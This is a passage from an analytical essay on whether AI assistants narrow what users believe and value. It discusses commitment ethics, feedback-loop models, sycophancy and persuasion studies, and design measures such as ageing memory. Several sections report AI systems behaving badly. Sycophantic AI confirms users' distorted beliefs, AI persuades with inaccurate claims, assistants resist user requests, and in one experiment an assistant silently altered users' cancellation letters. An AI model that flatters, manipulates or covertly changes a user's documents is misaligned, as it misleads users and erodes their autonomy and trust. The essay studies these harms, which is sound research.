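The argument from later selves undermines the young man's claim as well as supporting it. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. The young man has not yet inherited anything, so if the middle-aged heir counts as someone else, the young man is giving away someone else's land. To defend his claim, we would have to count the two as the same person when the young man gives the estates away and as different people when the heir loses his say over them. Some readers will still side with the wife because they think the peasants should have the land, but the argument would support her refusal just as strongly if her husband had been a young conservative who made her promise to block any later gift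 to the peasants.

Alice's case is easier because less is at stake. Her rule binds only the assistant, and she can call the restaurant herself. If she made the rule for evenings like this one, the assistant can refuse her request tonight without doing her much harm. But if she cancels the rule after breakfast and explains that her latest tests were clear, the assistant has no good reason to hold her to it.

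### Commitments with and without an exit

In *On Liberty*, Mill accepts that people should generally keep their agreements but denies that they can sell themselves into slavery. He argues that a person's freedom does not include being allowed "to alienate his freedom", because others should respect his choices out of regard for his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it.

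He gives another reason that bears directly on uncertainty. A person's voluntary choices are evidence that he finds his situation desirable, or at least endurable, but his staying is not evidence of this once he cannot leave. Suppose the lawyer could leave her teaching post by repaying a £5,000 training grant. If she understands her options and stays, others can infer that she doesn't think leaving would be worth more than £5,000 to her. An assistant therefore has some way to detect its own mistakes if the person can leave a commitment.

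Someone who believes in settling can accept most of this. Mill grants that ordinary life continually requires people to accept limits on their freedom, and a marriage that allows divorce is still a marriage. But he goes further than banning slavery, and doubts that any engagement, except those about money, should leave a person no liberty to withdraw. The law often lets people withdraw. Lang points out that they may revise their wills and advance directives, divorce, and revoke consent, and explains this by the general acceptance that values can really change.

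A person who leaves may still have obligations to others. Mill argues that someone who encourages others to build their plans around a promise acquires obligations to them, which circumstances may override but he cannot ignore. If the lawyer has promised her pupils that she will stay until their exams, changing her mind in March does not cancel her obligation to them. The obligation protects people who relied on her without preventing her from leaving.

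Being unable to undo a commitment is less serious when the commitment is brief. Ulysses could not untie himself, but only until the ship had passed the Sirens. The Russian's gift would last for the rest of his life. But the document, like Alice's rule, restricts his actions and leaves him free to change his mind. He has already done so, which shows that his socialism did not lock him in. Of Elster's methods, keeping oneself from knowing about an option comes closest to lock-in. If a believer asks his assistant to remove every argument against his faith from his reading, he may no longer be able to discover that he should reconsider.

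### How an assistant can err in both directions

Suppose two men tell their assistants to screen out messages from old friends. One is two years sober, and the friends are people he used to drink with. The other has joined a controlling group that wants him to cut off outsiders. If the assistants suspect lock-in and pass the messages on, they may undermine the first man's recovery. If they respect both instructions as considered commitments, they help to isolate the second man.

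The right policy can depend on numbers that an assistant does not have. Suppose 100 people have each told their assistants to drop a subject. Raising it once more harms each settled person by 1 point. It also frees one in ten of the locked-in people, and each person freed gains 50 points. If 10 of the 100 are locked in, the reminders do 50 points of good and 90 of harm. If 25 are locked in, they do 125 points of good and 75 of harm. Reminding people and staying silent are equally good when one person in six is locked in, and an assistant that cannot tell the two groups apart will not know whether the actual share is above or below that. If the subject is alcohol and a reminder harms a settled person by 5 points, the break-even share rises to one in two.

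These calculations also leave out the entitlement to settle a question, which is what matters most on this view. If the former lawyer is entitled to close the question of her career, then her assistant may wrong her by reopening it, even if the average user would benefit. But because the entitlement is hers, an assistant can also violate it by treating a passing remark as a vow.

### Who may close a question, and for how long

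Much of the conflict disappears if an assistant stays quiet about a question the person has settled and helps promptly when the person reopens it. The former lawyer would hear no more about partnership until she asked. This approach does not help Alice, who wanted the assistant to stand in her way, or the believer, whose filter may remove whatever would have led him to ask.

In those cases, someone has to decide whether the question stays settled. The earlier self knows what the commitment was for, but the later self has to live with it and may have learned something since. A trusted person such as the Russian's wife may judge better than either, but she too has an interest in what happens to the estates. If the assistant decides, it will apply its developer's assumptions about which changes of mind are lapses.

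Developers must also decide how long a user's instruction to treat a question as settled should last. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that engagements involving personal services should be legally binding only for a limited time. A developer could similarly make such instructions lapse after a year unless the user renewed them. People who put openness first would see this as an easy way to protect users against mistakes. Someone who has taken a vow for life could object that the developer had turned it into a series of one-year vows.

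## Evidence on whether AI assistants narrow what people believe and value

All five views suppose that an assistant could lock a person in. To find out whether assistants actually do this, researchers have measured four things. The first is influence, which is whether an assistant changes the lawyer's opinion of partnership. The second is loss of diversity, which is whether lawyers who use the same assistant come to think more alike. The third is persistence, which is whether the lawyer's changed opinion is still there a year later. The fourth is resistance to later evidence, which is whether she stops responding to good reasons for changing her opinion again.

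A person's beliefs are locked in only if she resists later evidence. She can show influence, persistence and a loss of diversity, and still change her mind when a friend shows her the right figures. There is now plenty of evidence that AI assistants influence people, some evidence of persistence and of diversity loss, and hardly any on whether people resist later evidence.

### How repeated agreement could fix a false belief

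Qiu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to link conversations with AI to lock-in, using a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chat logs.

In the model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at each step. The AI also learns each person's belief, and each person learns the AI's, but the people do not talk to one another. The AI gives each person's belief weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence unchanged, 0.5 means halving it, and anything above 1 means increasing it.

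People and AI both mistake their own returning opinions for independent evidence. A person's confidence therefore passes to the AI and comes back to her along with everyone else's. On each round trip, this borrowed confidence is multiplied by:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is below 1, each returning copy of the old evidence counts for less than the one before, so new measurements eventually outweigh it and everyone arrives at the truth. If the product is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while measurements keep coming in at a steady rate. People's initial errors are then locked in, because they keep seeing new evidence but it can never outweigh the borrowed confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth is then zero. When they set the product to 1.1, all 15 of their numerical runs settled on a false value.

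With 101 agents, the threshold is low. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any trust above 0.1 each way is enough to make false beliefs permanent. With a million users, any trust above 0.001 each way would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues add in a footnote that people usually give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out, and false beliefs become permanent only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The threshold therefore depends on how training combines what many users say, which the researchers assume rather than measure.

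For one person and one assistant, *N* − 1 is 1, so the product of the two weights must exceed 1. At least one of them therefore has to treat the other's opinions as more confident than stated. If the lawyer takes her assistant's opinions at 80 per cent of their stated confidence, the assistant has to take hers at more than 125 per cent. The assistant would overstate her confidence if, for example, it treated "I suppose I'd like to be a partner" as a firm ambition.

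If the two take each other exactly at face value, the product is 1, and the lawyer still reaches the truth in the long run, though she becomes overconfident on the way. Her confidence doubles with every exchange only if she adds the assistant's reply to everything she already thinks, including what she took from its earlier replies. In the full model, she starts each time from her own measurements and adds only the assistant's latest belief.

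The model fits questions that have an answer, such as how many associates become partners. It fits the lawyer's wish for partnership less well, because there may be no correct answer about what she should want. It also leaves out people who check facts elsewhere and AI systems that learn from sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues accept that both could prevent lock-in but say that nobody knows how strong these effects are.

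### Simulated people and real chat logs

In their simulation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an expert whom all 100 consulted in every round. The expert had no knowledge of its own. It combined the 100 opinions and sent the result back. The four topics were population decline, the quality of public debate since 2016, the Citizens United ruling, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to step down from the Supreme Court.

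A larger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme stance at each end. On every topic, the group converged near 0.1 or near 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate, opinions started in two camps with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9.

These simulated people were told how far to trust the expert and had nobody else to listen to, so it isn't surprising that they converged. Nobody showed them contrary evidence afterwards to see whether they would move back. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include such evidence, because people are locked in only if they find it hard to take in.

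Findings about groups of language models may also not hold for groups that include people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of participants revised stories. The all-AI networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from Gaubert and colleagues that mixed networks end up less polarised.

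The chat logs come from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site that gave people access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured the size of the smallest branch containing two concepts picked at random from what users wrote. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that two random concepts typically share a branch of a thousand. The main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

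If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, the diversity of those ideas should fall over time, and it should begin to fall faster whenever a version of the model trained on more recent human data replaces the old one. The second prediction is the more useful test because most other influences on what people write do not change abruptly on the day of an update.

The diversity of value-laden concepts turned downwards at all three model updates with enough data, though for the last GPT-3.5 update this result depended on how diversity was measured. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, possibly because users were learning to do more with it.

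A fall across the whole site could have occurred because different people were using it, so the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for user identity, date, language and other factors. All six of their measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. One alternative explanation is that each new version was better at certain tasks and people settled into using it for those. What people type is also an imperfect record of what they believe, since a man who asks only about Catholic doctrine for a month may be leaving the Church.

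The models are also old versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer ones. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies could run a better test, because they hold longer records and can randomise what users receive. Research on recommender systems suggests the answer may not be simple, since randomised trials have found that feeds create echo chambers, other studies have found the opposite, and systematic reviews have not settled the matter.

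### When the AI agrees with the user

Experiments on individuals leave little doubt that AI can influence what people think. Qiu and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues (2023) as showing that language models can influence people's opinions while helping them write. Glickman and Sharot found that small biases in judgement can grow as people and AI interact. But some of this work uses artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, and provides little evidence about the effects of months of ordinary conversation.

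Newer trials study sycophancy, the closest thing in practice to an assistant that repeats a person's view back to them with more confidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

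In a companion experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel, and the effect on how right they felt was twice as large. But the comparison group read a reply that sided against them, so part of this effect may come from the critical AI changing people's minds rather than the agreeable AI entrenching their views.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains that an AI can mislead people without telling them anything false. In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example does follow the rule, but the chatbot picked it to fit the guess.

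Suppose the narrow rule allows 50 sequences and the real one allows 1,000. Someone who thinks the chatbot picks examples at random will consider 8-10-12 twenty times likelier under the narrow rule. If she starts with even odds, she will be 95 per cent sure of the narrow rule after one such example and over 99 per cent sure after two. But the chatbot would have shown her the same examples whichever rule was true. She becomes overconfident without any bias of her own, because she is wrong about how the chatbot picks examples.

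In the experiment, people gave their guess and their confidence in it over three rounds with a version of GPT-5.1.

| Chatbot's instructions | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed list of random even sequences | 29.5% |
| Give examples that contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Give examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no guidance on examples | 5.9% |

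The chatbot without special guidance did worst, and it raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. The difference between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Batista and Griffiths's experiment does not show whether an agreeable chatbot locks in beliefs, because they did not take people who had spent three rounds with one and then show them the random sequences. Comparing how often those people and newcomers found the rule would have shown whether agreement had only delayed them or had left them less able to learn from good evidence.

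Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. The agreeable AI left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one did. It had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility.

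This counts against the idea that agreement steadily hardens people's opinions, at least over three weeks with an AI that kept no memory of past conversations. But Batista and Griffiths cite earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

People's preferences about where to go for advice did change. On average, they still preferred close friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeable AI than with the neutral one. People who used the agreeable AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 against 5.70. People spent as much time with others as before. If the lawyer still had dinner with her two friends but no longer asked what they thought of her career, she would hear fewer reasons to reconsider it. That would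 be an indirect route to lock-in, but the trial did not follow people long enough to show whether it happens.

### Personalisation and memory

The lawyer's assistant both agreed with her and remembered her, and little research has examined whether memory makes people's views harder to change. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them.

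Personalisation mostly made no difference. It didn't make people feel closer to the AI or more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. At first, people with a personalised AI were less inclined to take its advice. Those whose AI had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions at the end, and the amount they disclosed grew faster from day to day. Both of these results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests.

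After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice, but people in the questionnaire group were not. The decline also appeared without personalisation, so memory can't be its main cause. Repeated use of the AI may be, but the study had no group without AI to test this.

The trial provides little evidence about an assistant like the lawyer's. By the last day, the AI had at most four conversations to remember, while hers had eighteen months of them. Akbulut and colleagues measured reliance, disclosure and attitudes to advice, but not whether people's beliefs about their relationships had changed or become harder to change.

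Reports from the public cover longer use but are much less systematic. Yang searched for accounts of assistants that resisted requests or brought up a user's history, and kept 109 of 7,786 candidate records. The records show that assistants do these things, but not how often, or whether the users became less able to change their minds.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better information about frequency. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which runs the site. The team looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, or lead her to make value judgements that are not her own or to act against her values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely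 shows what the user went on to think or do.

Severe disempowerment potential most often involved distorting a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

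In a typical case of reality distortion, a user voices a suspicion, the AI emphatically confirms it, and the user builds on that confirmation. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations about value judgements more often stayed at the same level, with the user repeatedly asking who was right in a single situation.

Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, often by sending an AI-drafted message that they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a distorted value judgement, but noted that people may not notice one for years.

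Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation. This may not be lock-in, because nobody had yet given them a good reason to doubt the belief. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they cannot tell whether users still held the belief the next day or after talking with a family member.

For the same reason, these figures do not show how many people are at risk. Consider users who each have 20 conversations a week, or 1,040 a year. If every conversation independently had a 0.076 per cent chance of severe reality distortion potential, about 55 per cent of these users would have at least one such conversation in a year. But if a small number of vulnerable people account for most of the cases, nearly everyone else would have none.

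The classification is imprecise too. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, that alone would produce about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

They also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common during that time, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase could be due to new models, users confiding more, or a change in who left ratings.

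Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only when they had come to regret something. A developer who relied on such ratings would miss harm that users don't notice, which is the kind most relevant to lock-in.

### How much one conversation can change, and for how long

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive current AI systems and people are. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. On a hundred-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an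 unrelated subject did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

This advantage seems to come from volume. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. People who respond to false claims as readily as to true ones are open to influence but are not showing reflective flexibility.

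The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, but it is the longest yet for persuasion by conversational AI.

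So one conversation of about 15 minutes can still have some effect most of a year later, but about six-sevenths of the original effect is gone by then. Most of these people were not locked in. However, an assistant that someone consults every day could renew its influence before it fades, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as a question for future research.

AI can also loosen beliefs that seem entrenched. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that dialogues with an AI produced a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories, even though many people would expect evidence to be useless against such beliefs. If a brief, factual conversation can weaken a belief like this, the believer was not completely locked in. She may just never have met anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer her particular reasons.

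Their average reduction of a fifth could mean that everyone became somewhat less convinced, or that one person in five gave up the belief and the other four, who might be locked in, kept it unchanged. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data on how people repeatedly revise their beliefs with AI and finds a pattern like the second. The average change described neither group of beliefs, because many reported beliefs did not move at all and a smaller number moved a good deal.

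The same method can also instill false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a later paper by Costello and colleagues (2026) in which language models effectively persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation corrects a false belief or creates one depends on the AI's goal. In Costello's 2024 experiments, the goal was to change people's minds. In the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, the AI confirmed whatever the user already suspected. So although AI can loosen people's beliefs, an ordinary assistant may not do so.

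### A trial that would test for lock-in

None of these studies tested whether long-term users of an assistant change their minds as readily as non-users when given good reason to. Tests of how assistants behave cannot replace such a study, because lock-in concerns the person's beliefs and values.

Researchers could recruit people who are undecided about an issue and randomly assign them, for six months, to an ordinary assistant with memory, the same assistant without memory, or no assistant. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which would let researchers outside AI companies run such experiments.

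After six months, the researchers would divide each group at random again. One part would read strong new evidence against their current view, another a flawed argument of the same length, and the rest something unrelated. The material should not come from the assistant, or the result would depend on how far people trust it. The main result would be:

lock-in effect = effect of good evidence without an assistant − effect of good evidence with one

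where the effect of good evidence is how much further people move after reading it than after reading the unrelated text. The flawed argument guards against a different problem. An assistant might leave people easier to move by good evidence only because it had left them easier to move by anything.

A difference between the groups would not by itself prove lock-in, because well-informed people should change their views less in response to new evidence. In a simple Bayesian model, a person who has 10 units of evidence for her view and receives 10 units for a different view should move halfway toward it. If an assistant has repeated her opinion back to her until she counts her 10 units as 30, she will move only a quarter of the way. But moving a quarter of the way would be correct if the assistant had instead given her 20 more units of real evidence for her view.

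To tell these cases apart, the researchers need to know what evidence each participant has seen. At least one question should therefore be about something the researchers invented, such as the effects of a fictional medicine. They could then calculate how much each participant's beliefs ought to change.

No such calculation exists for values, but participants could supply their own standard by writing down at the start what would make them reconsider. The lawyer might write that she would think again if fewer than one associate in five became a partner. If that turned out to be true, the researchers would tell her six months later. She might have changed her standard for good reasons by then, so they would have to ask. It would be worrying if people with assistants dismissed their own earlier standards much more often than people without, and could say less about why.

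The analysis should measure the average change in people's views and also count the people whose views do not change at all. Suppose good evidence changes the minds of 50 per cent of people without an assistant and 40 per cent of those with one, while the unrelated text changes 5 per cent in both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 460 people for each combination of group and text, or about 4,100 people completing the study across three groups and three texts.

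About 69 per cent of those who had discussed policies took part again in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. At that rate, the trial would have to start with about 6,000 people. The AI and human persuaders in those experiments talked to more people than that (6,923), but six months of use would be far more expensive to organise than a few conversations.

Finally, everyone would stop using their assistant for a month, and the researchers would repeat the test with new evidence. If people then responded normally, the assistant had weakened their response only while they were using it. If they still failed to respond, the case for lock-in would be much stronger. A trial that found nothing would rule out large effects within six months, but not over the eighteen months that the lawyer had used her assistant.

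## What an assistant can do to keep a person able to reconsider

Developers are already deciding how assistants remember and advise people, though no one has yet run a trial that would test for lock-in. An invented case shows what they have to decide. In her first week at university, a medical student told her assistant to keep her on course to become a doctor, even when she complained. The assistant has a long memory and has planned her revision ever since. Now in her third year, she has missed four of her last ten ward sessions, but she stayed late at the other six to talk to patients. Last month she asked how people leave medicine, and the next day she asked for harder practice questions. She also says she has no other talent, citing a physics paper she failed at seventeen and a rejection from the student newspaper.

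On Tuesday night she asks for a six-week revision plan and adds that she doesn't know why she bothers. She has until Friday to apply for a year's leave, after which she could come back. If she withdraws from the course instead, she cannot return.

### Five answers to the student

All five views allow the assistant to write the revision plan. They differ on what else it should do, especially on how it should treat her belief that she has no other talent.

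An assistant that tries to learn what she wants and serve it would treat Tuesday's remark as evidence. It should also see that her staying on the course reveals little about what she wants, because a student who loves medicine would stay, and so would one who wants to leave but thinks she could do nothing else. It might therefore ask what she would choose if she knew she would be good at several jobs. This can help if she already has an answer. If she doesn't, the question may prompt her to make one up, and the assistant would then base its plans on that answer.

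An assistant that tries to let her develop as she would have without it would say nothing about her career if no one else would have raised the subject. But it has spent more than two years keeping her on course, so it has already influenced her present outlook, and it is hard to know how she would have developed otherwise. If a tutor would by now have persuaded her that one physics paper proves little, the assistant's silence leaves her less able to reconsider than she would have been without it.

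To keep her options open, the assistant would tell her about the leave and encourage her to sit the exams, since passing them would let her continue without obliging her to. It might also suggest a summer job outside medicine. The disagreement here is over which options are worth their drawbacks. A year's leave, for example, would delay her first salary and separate her from her year group.

To protect how she changes her mind, the assistant would concentrate on the belief about talent, because that belief restricts her thinking and has little to support it. It could add that its own records wouldn't show her other talents even if she had several, because she has talked to it almost entirely about medicine. It would not mind whether she stayed or left, but it would care whether she could assess what it tells her and reject it, which may be hard late on a Tuesday night.

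If she is entitled to settle the question, the assistant should honour her original instruction, which anticipated complaints. It could still correct a mistake about her prospects without asking her to reconsider her career. What it should do depends on whether this is the sort of complaint she had in mind. Her question about how people leave medicine suggests it may be more than that.

The assistant probably won't resolve these disagreements by Friday, but it can act in ways that do less damage if its guess about her is wrong.

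### Guessing provisionally and asking when it matters

The assistant could keep several hypotheses about what a person wants and look for evidence that separates them, instead of storing "wants to be a doctor" as a fact. Suppose she is having doubts, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants to be a doctor but is exhausted, and a 40 per cent chance that she wants to leave medicine but sees no alternative. It suggests a week off. If she is exhausted, her doubts have an 80 per cent chance of fading; if she wants to leave, the chance is only 20 per cent. The probability that she wants to leave therefore rises to 73 per cent if the doubts persist and falls to 14 per cent if they fade.

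This makes the assistant's plans less definite, and somebody has to choose the hypotheses. The assistant should also reserve some probability for explanations it has not listed, such as an illness that needs treatment.

A question is worth the interruption only if the answer could change what the assistant does. The revision plan would be the same under both hypotheses, so the assistant can write it without asking about her career. What it does about the application for leave could depend on her answer, so it could ask her before Friday whether she wants to apply.

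Yang tested a version of asking first in the investment experiment, where 61 people who requested a cancellation letter had to choose between hearing the assistant's view and going straight to the letter. Thirty-seven chose to hear the view. Only 60.7 per cent of the 61 sent a letter, compared with 88.3 per cent of those who received theirs immediately, though every letter they sent was the one they had asked for. A similar share, 59.6 per cent, sent a letter when the assistant openly resisted.

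Yang therefore recommends pausing to ask only when the stakes justify it. But some people who didn't send their letters may have stopped to reconsider, which is one purpose of asking. The experiment cannot distinguish them from people who found the extra step annoying.

A person's doubts may also make an assistant less willing to help her change course. In Yang's tests with the simulated executive, Kimi K2.6 wrote the letter reinstating the employee in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had always defended the removal, and in 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the student's wavering could lead an assistant to resist her when she needs help with whichever choice she makes.

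An assistant can have an opinion without imposing it. GPT-5.5 never withheld a document from Yang's executive, and whenever the executive then asked for its opinion, it gave one based on their conversation. The student's assistant could likewise write her leave application and tell her what it thinks if she asks.

The assistant should not slip that opinion into the application. Of the 60 people whose cancellation letter Yang's assistant had silently changed, 45 sent the changed version. Eleven of them said afterwards that they still meant to cancel. People whose letter was changed were no more likely to feel the assistant was trying to change their minds than people who got the letter they had requested. Yang recommends that systems disclose any important departure from a request outside the document itself and get the user's explicit approval.

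### Irreversible steps

The assistant should check with a person more readily before steps that she cannot undo. Suppose each check takes 1 point of her time and attention, and reliably catches a mistake. If reversing a mistaken step would take 5 points, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 20 per cent. If the step is permanent and a mistake would do 100 points of harm, the threshold is 1 per cent. So the assistant could draft an application for leave without much discussion but should check carefully before sending a notice of withdrawal.

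Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the assistant delays until Saturday, she loses this year's chance to take leave. A rule that covers only large steps would miss a long series of small ones, such as the weekly plans that gradually cut the lawyer off from her friends.

### Memory that ages and that she can inspect

An assistant could record when a person stated a preference, along with the wording and circumstances, and give the preference less weight as it gets older. If the weight halved every year, the student's instruction from her first week would now count for less than a quarter of what it did. The assistant should not discount an allergy in this way, or a commitment she has asked it to preserve for longer.

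Only statements that she makes unprompted should count fully as renewals. If the assistant asks every September whether she still wants to be a doctor, and she says yes out of habit, the record will look up to date even though she hasn't thought about the question. Letting preferences lapse does mean that she has to repeat herself more often, which memory was supposed to prevent.

She should also be able to see what the assistant has stored. An entry might read: "Aim: become a doctor. Source: her instruction in the first week. Not discussed since." Another might be a guess, such as that she gets discouraged after exams, which the assistant should label as a guess so that she can correct it. But a profile can influence the person who reads it. If she reads that she gets discouraged after exams, she may start to explain every doubt that way.

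Yang adds that people should not have to correct their profile before the assistant will follow a new instruction. If the student asks for the leave form, the assistant should give it to her even if her profile still includes a note that nothing must distract her from medicine.

### Counter-arguments and untailored facts

Just before she acts on a view, the assistant could offer her the best case against it. If she intends to stay because she thinks she has no other talent, it would point out that two early setbacks show little about the many kinds of work she has never tried. If she intends to withdraw, it would mention the hours she chose to spend with patients. Always arguing for the same side would push her toward it, and raising the other side every week would make it hard for her to settle anything.

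In opinion-change experiments, AI has persuaded people with inaccurate claims, so an assistant that argues against a student's view should make a few claims she can check rather than overwhelm her with many. If she is distressed, she may also take the best case against her view as further proof that she is failing.

The assistant should not choose facts to suit her opinions. It can select figures for third-year students, since she is one, and explain them in terms she knows. But if she asks what happens to people who leave medicine, her belief that she has no other talent should not affect which outcomes it reports. Yang cites work by Jain and colleagues in which giving models a memory profile of the user could make them more sycophantic. A developer could check for this by comparing answers to the same factual question with and without her profile. Personalized answers are often more engaging,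 so some users would find the neutral ones less helpful.

Researchers have tested some of these measures on people and others only in simulation. The table gives a test that bears on each.

| Measure | Relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several hypotheses | Simulated choices, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence |
| Asking first | Experiment with people, by Yang | Letters stayed faithful, but fewer people sent one |
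| Care with irreversible steps | Small simulated worlds, by Turner and colleagues | Systems caused less unintended damage |
| Letting preferences lapse | Simulated populations, by Tomašev and colleagues | Faster updating of the stored picture shortened delays in changing values |
| Counter-arguments | Three-week trial, by Ibrahim and colleagues | A challenging AI left people less certain than an agreeable one |
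| Untailored facts | Number puzzle, by Batista and Griffiths | More people found the rule from random examples than from ones that fitted their guess |

Yang cites interfaces that show people their profiles and let them resolve conflicts between new intentions and stored ones. None of the tests in the table measured lock-in itself.

### A framework for reflection and six journaling apps

Some AI products already try to help people think about their lives. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles for such products, meant to protect a person's reflective agency, which is her capacity to interpret her experiences for herself.

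"Internal origination" means that reflection starts with the user, so the assistant would not begin by offering the student a theory about why she missed her ward sessions. "Calibrated responsiveness" means giving more help when she is struggling and less when she wants to think alone. "Reflective ambiguity" means leaving several interpretations open, and "transparency of mediation" means showing how the system reached its suggestions. "Self-continuity and ethical flourishing" means helping her connect her present thoughts with her past and with her values, while encouraging her to question them.

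The first two principles can conflict. A system that always waits for a student to start reflecting won't help one who never does, but a system that judges when to step in has to monitor her moods. Kim and colleagues warn that such monitoring takes a lot of personal data and that very responsive systems may confirm distorted beliefs. They suggest offering help that users can accept, postpone or reject.

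Researchers compared six journaling and chat apps (Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper) by using them, reading the companies' descriptions, and noting whether the user or the system led each part of the process. Day One left most of the reflection to the user. Mindsera automatically summarised entries, tracked recurring topics over time, and could describe someone's mood as 25 per cent stress and 75 per cent frustration. Wysa kept each session separate. When a user reported continuing stress, it suggested a gratitude list by default, which might comfort the user but would not help them find out why they were stressed.

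Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start reflecting on their own initiative always or most of the time. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded on their entries with prompts or interpretations, and ten when it condensed them into summaries or tags. If the AI misread an entry, eleven wanted an easy way to correct it, and six wanted an apology and the choice whether to update it. Nobody chose follow-up questions or an automatic update. These users, at least, preferred editing a profile to being questioned about it.

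Twenty people are too few to show what users in general want, and Kim and colleagues note that what users prefer may not be what helps them in the long run. Their review describes what the apps do but does not measure whether any of them made people better at reflecting.

### Developers' written rules

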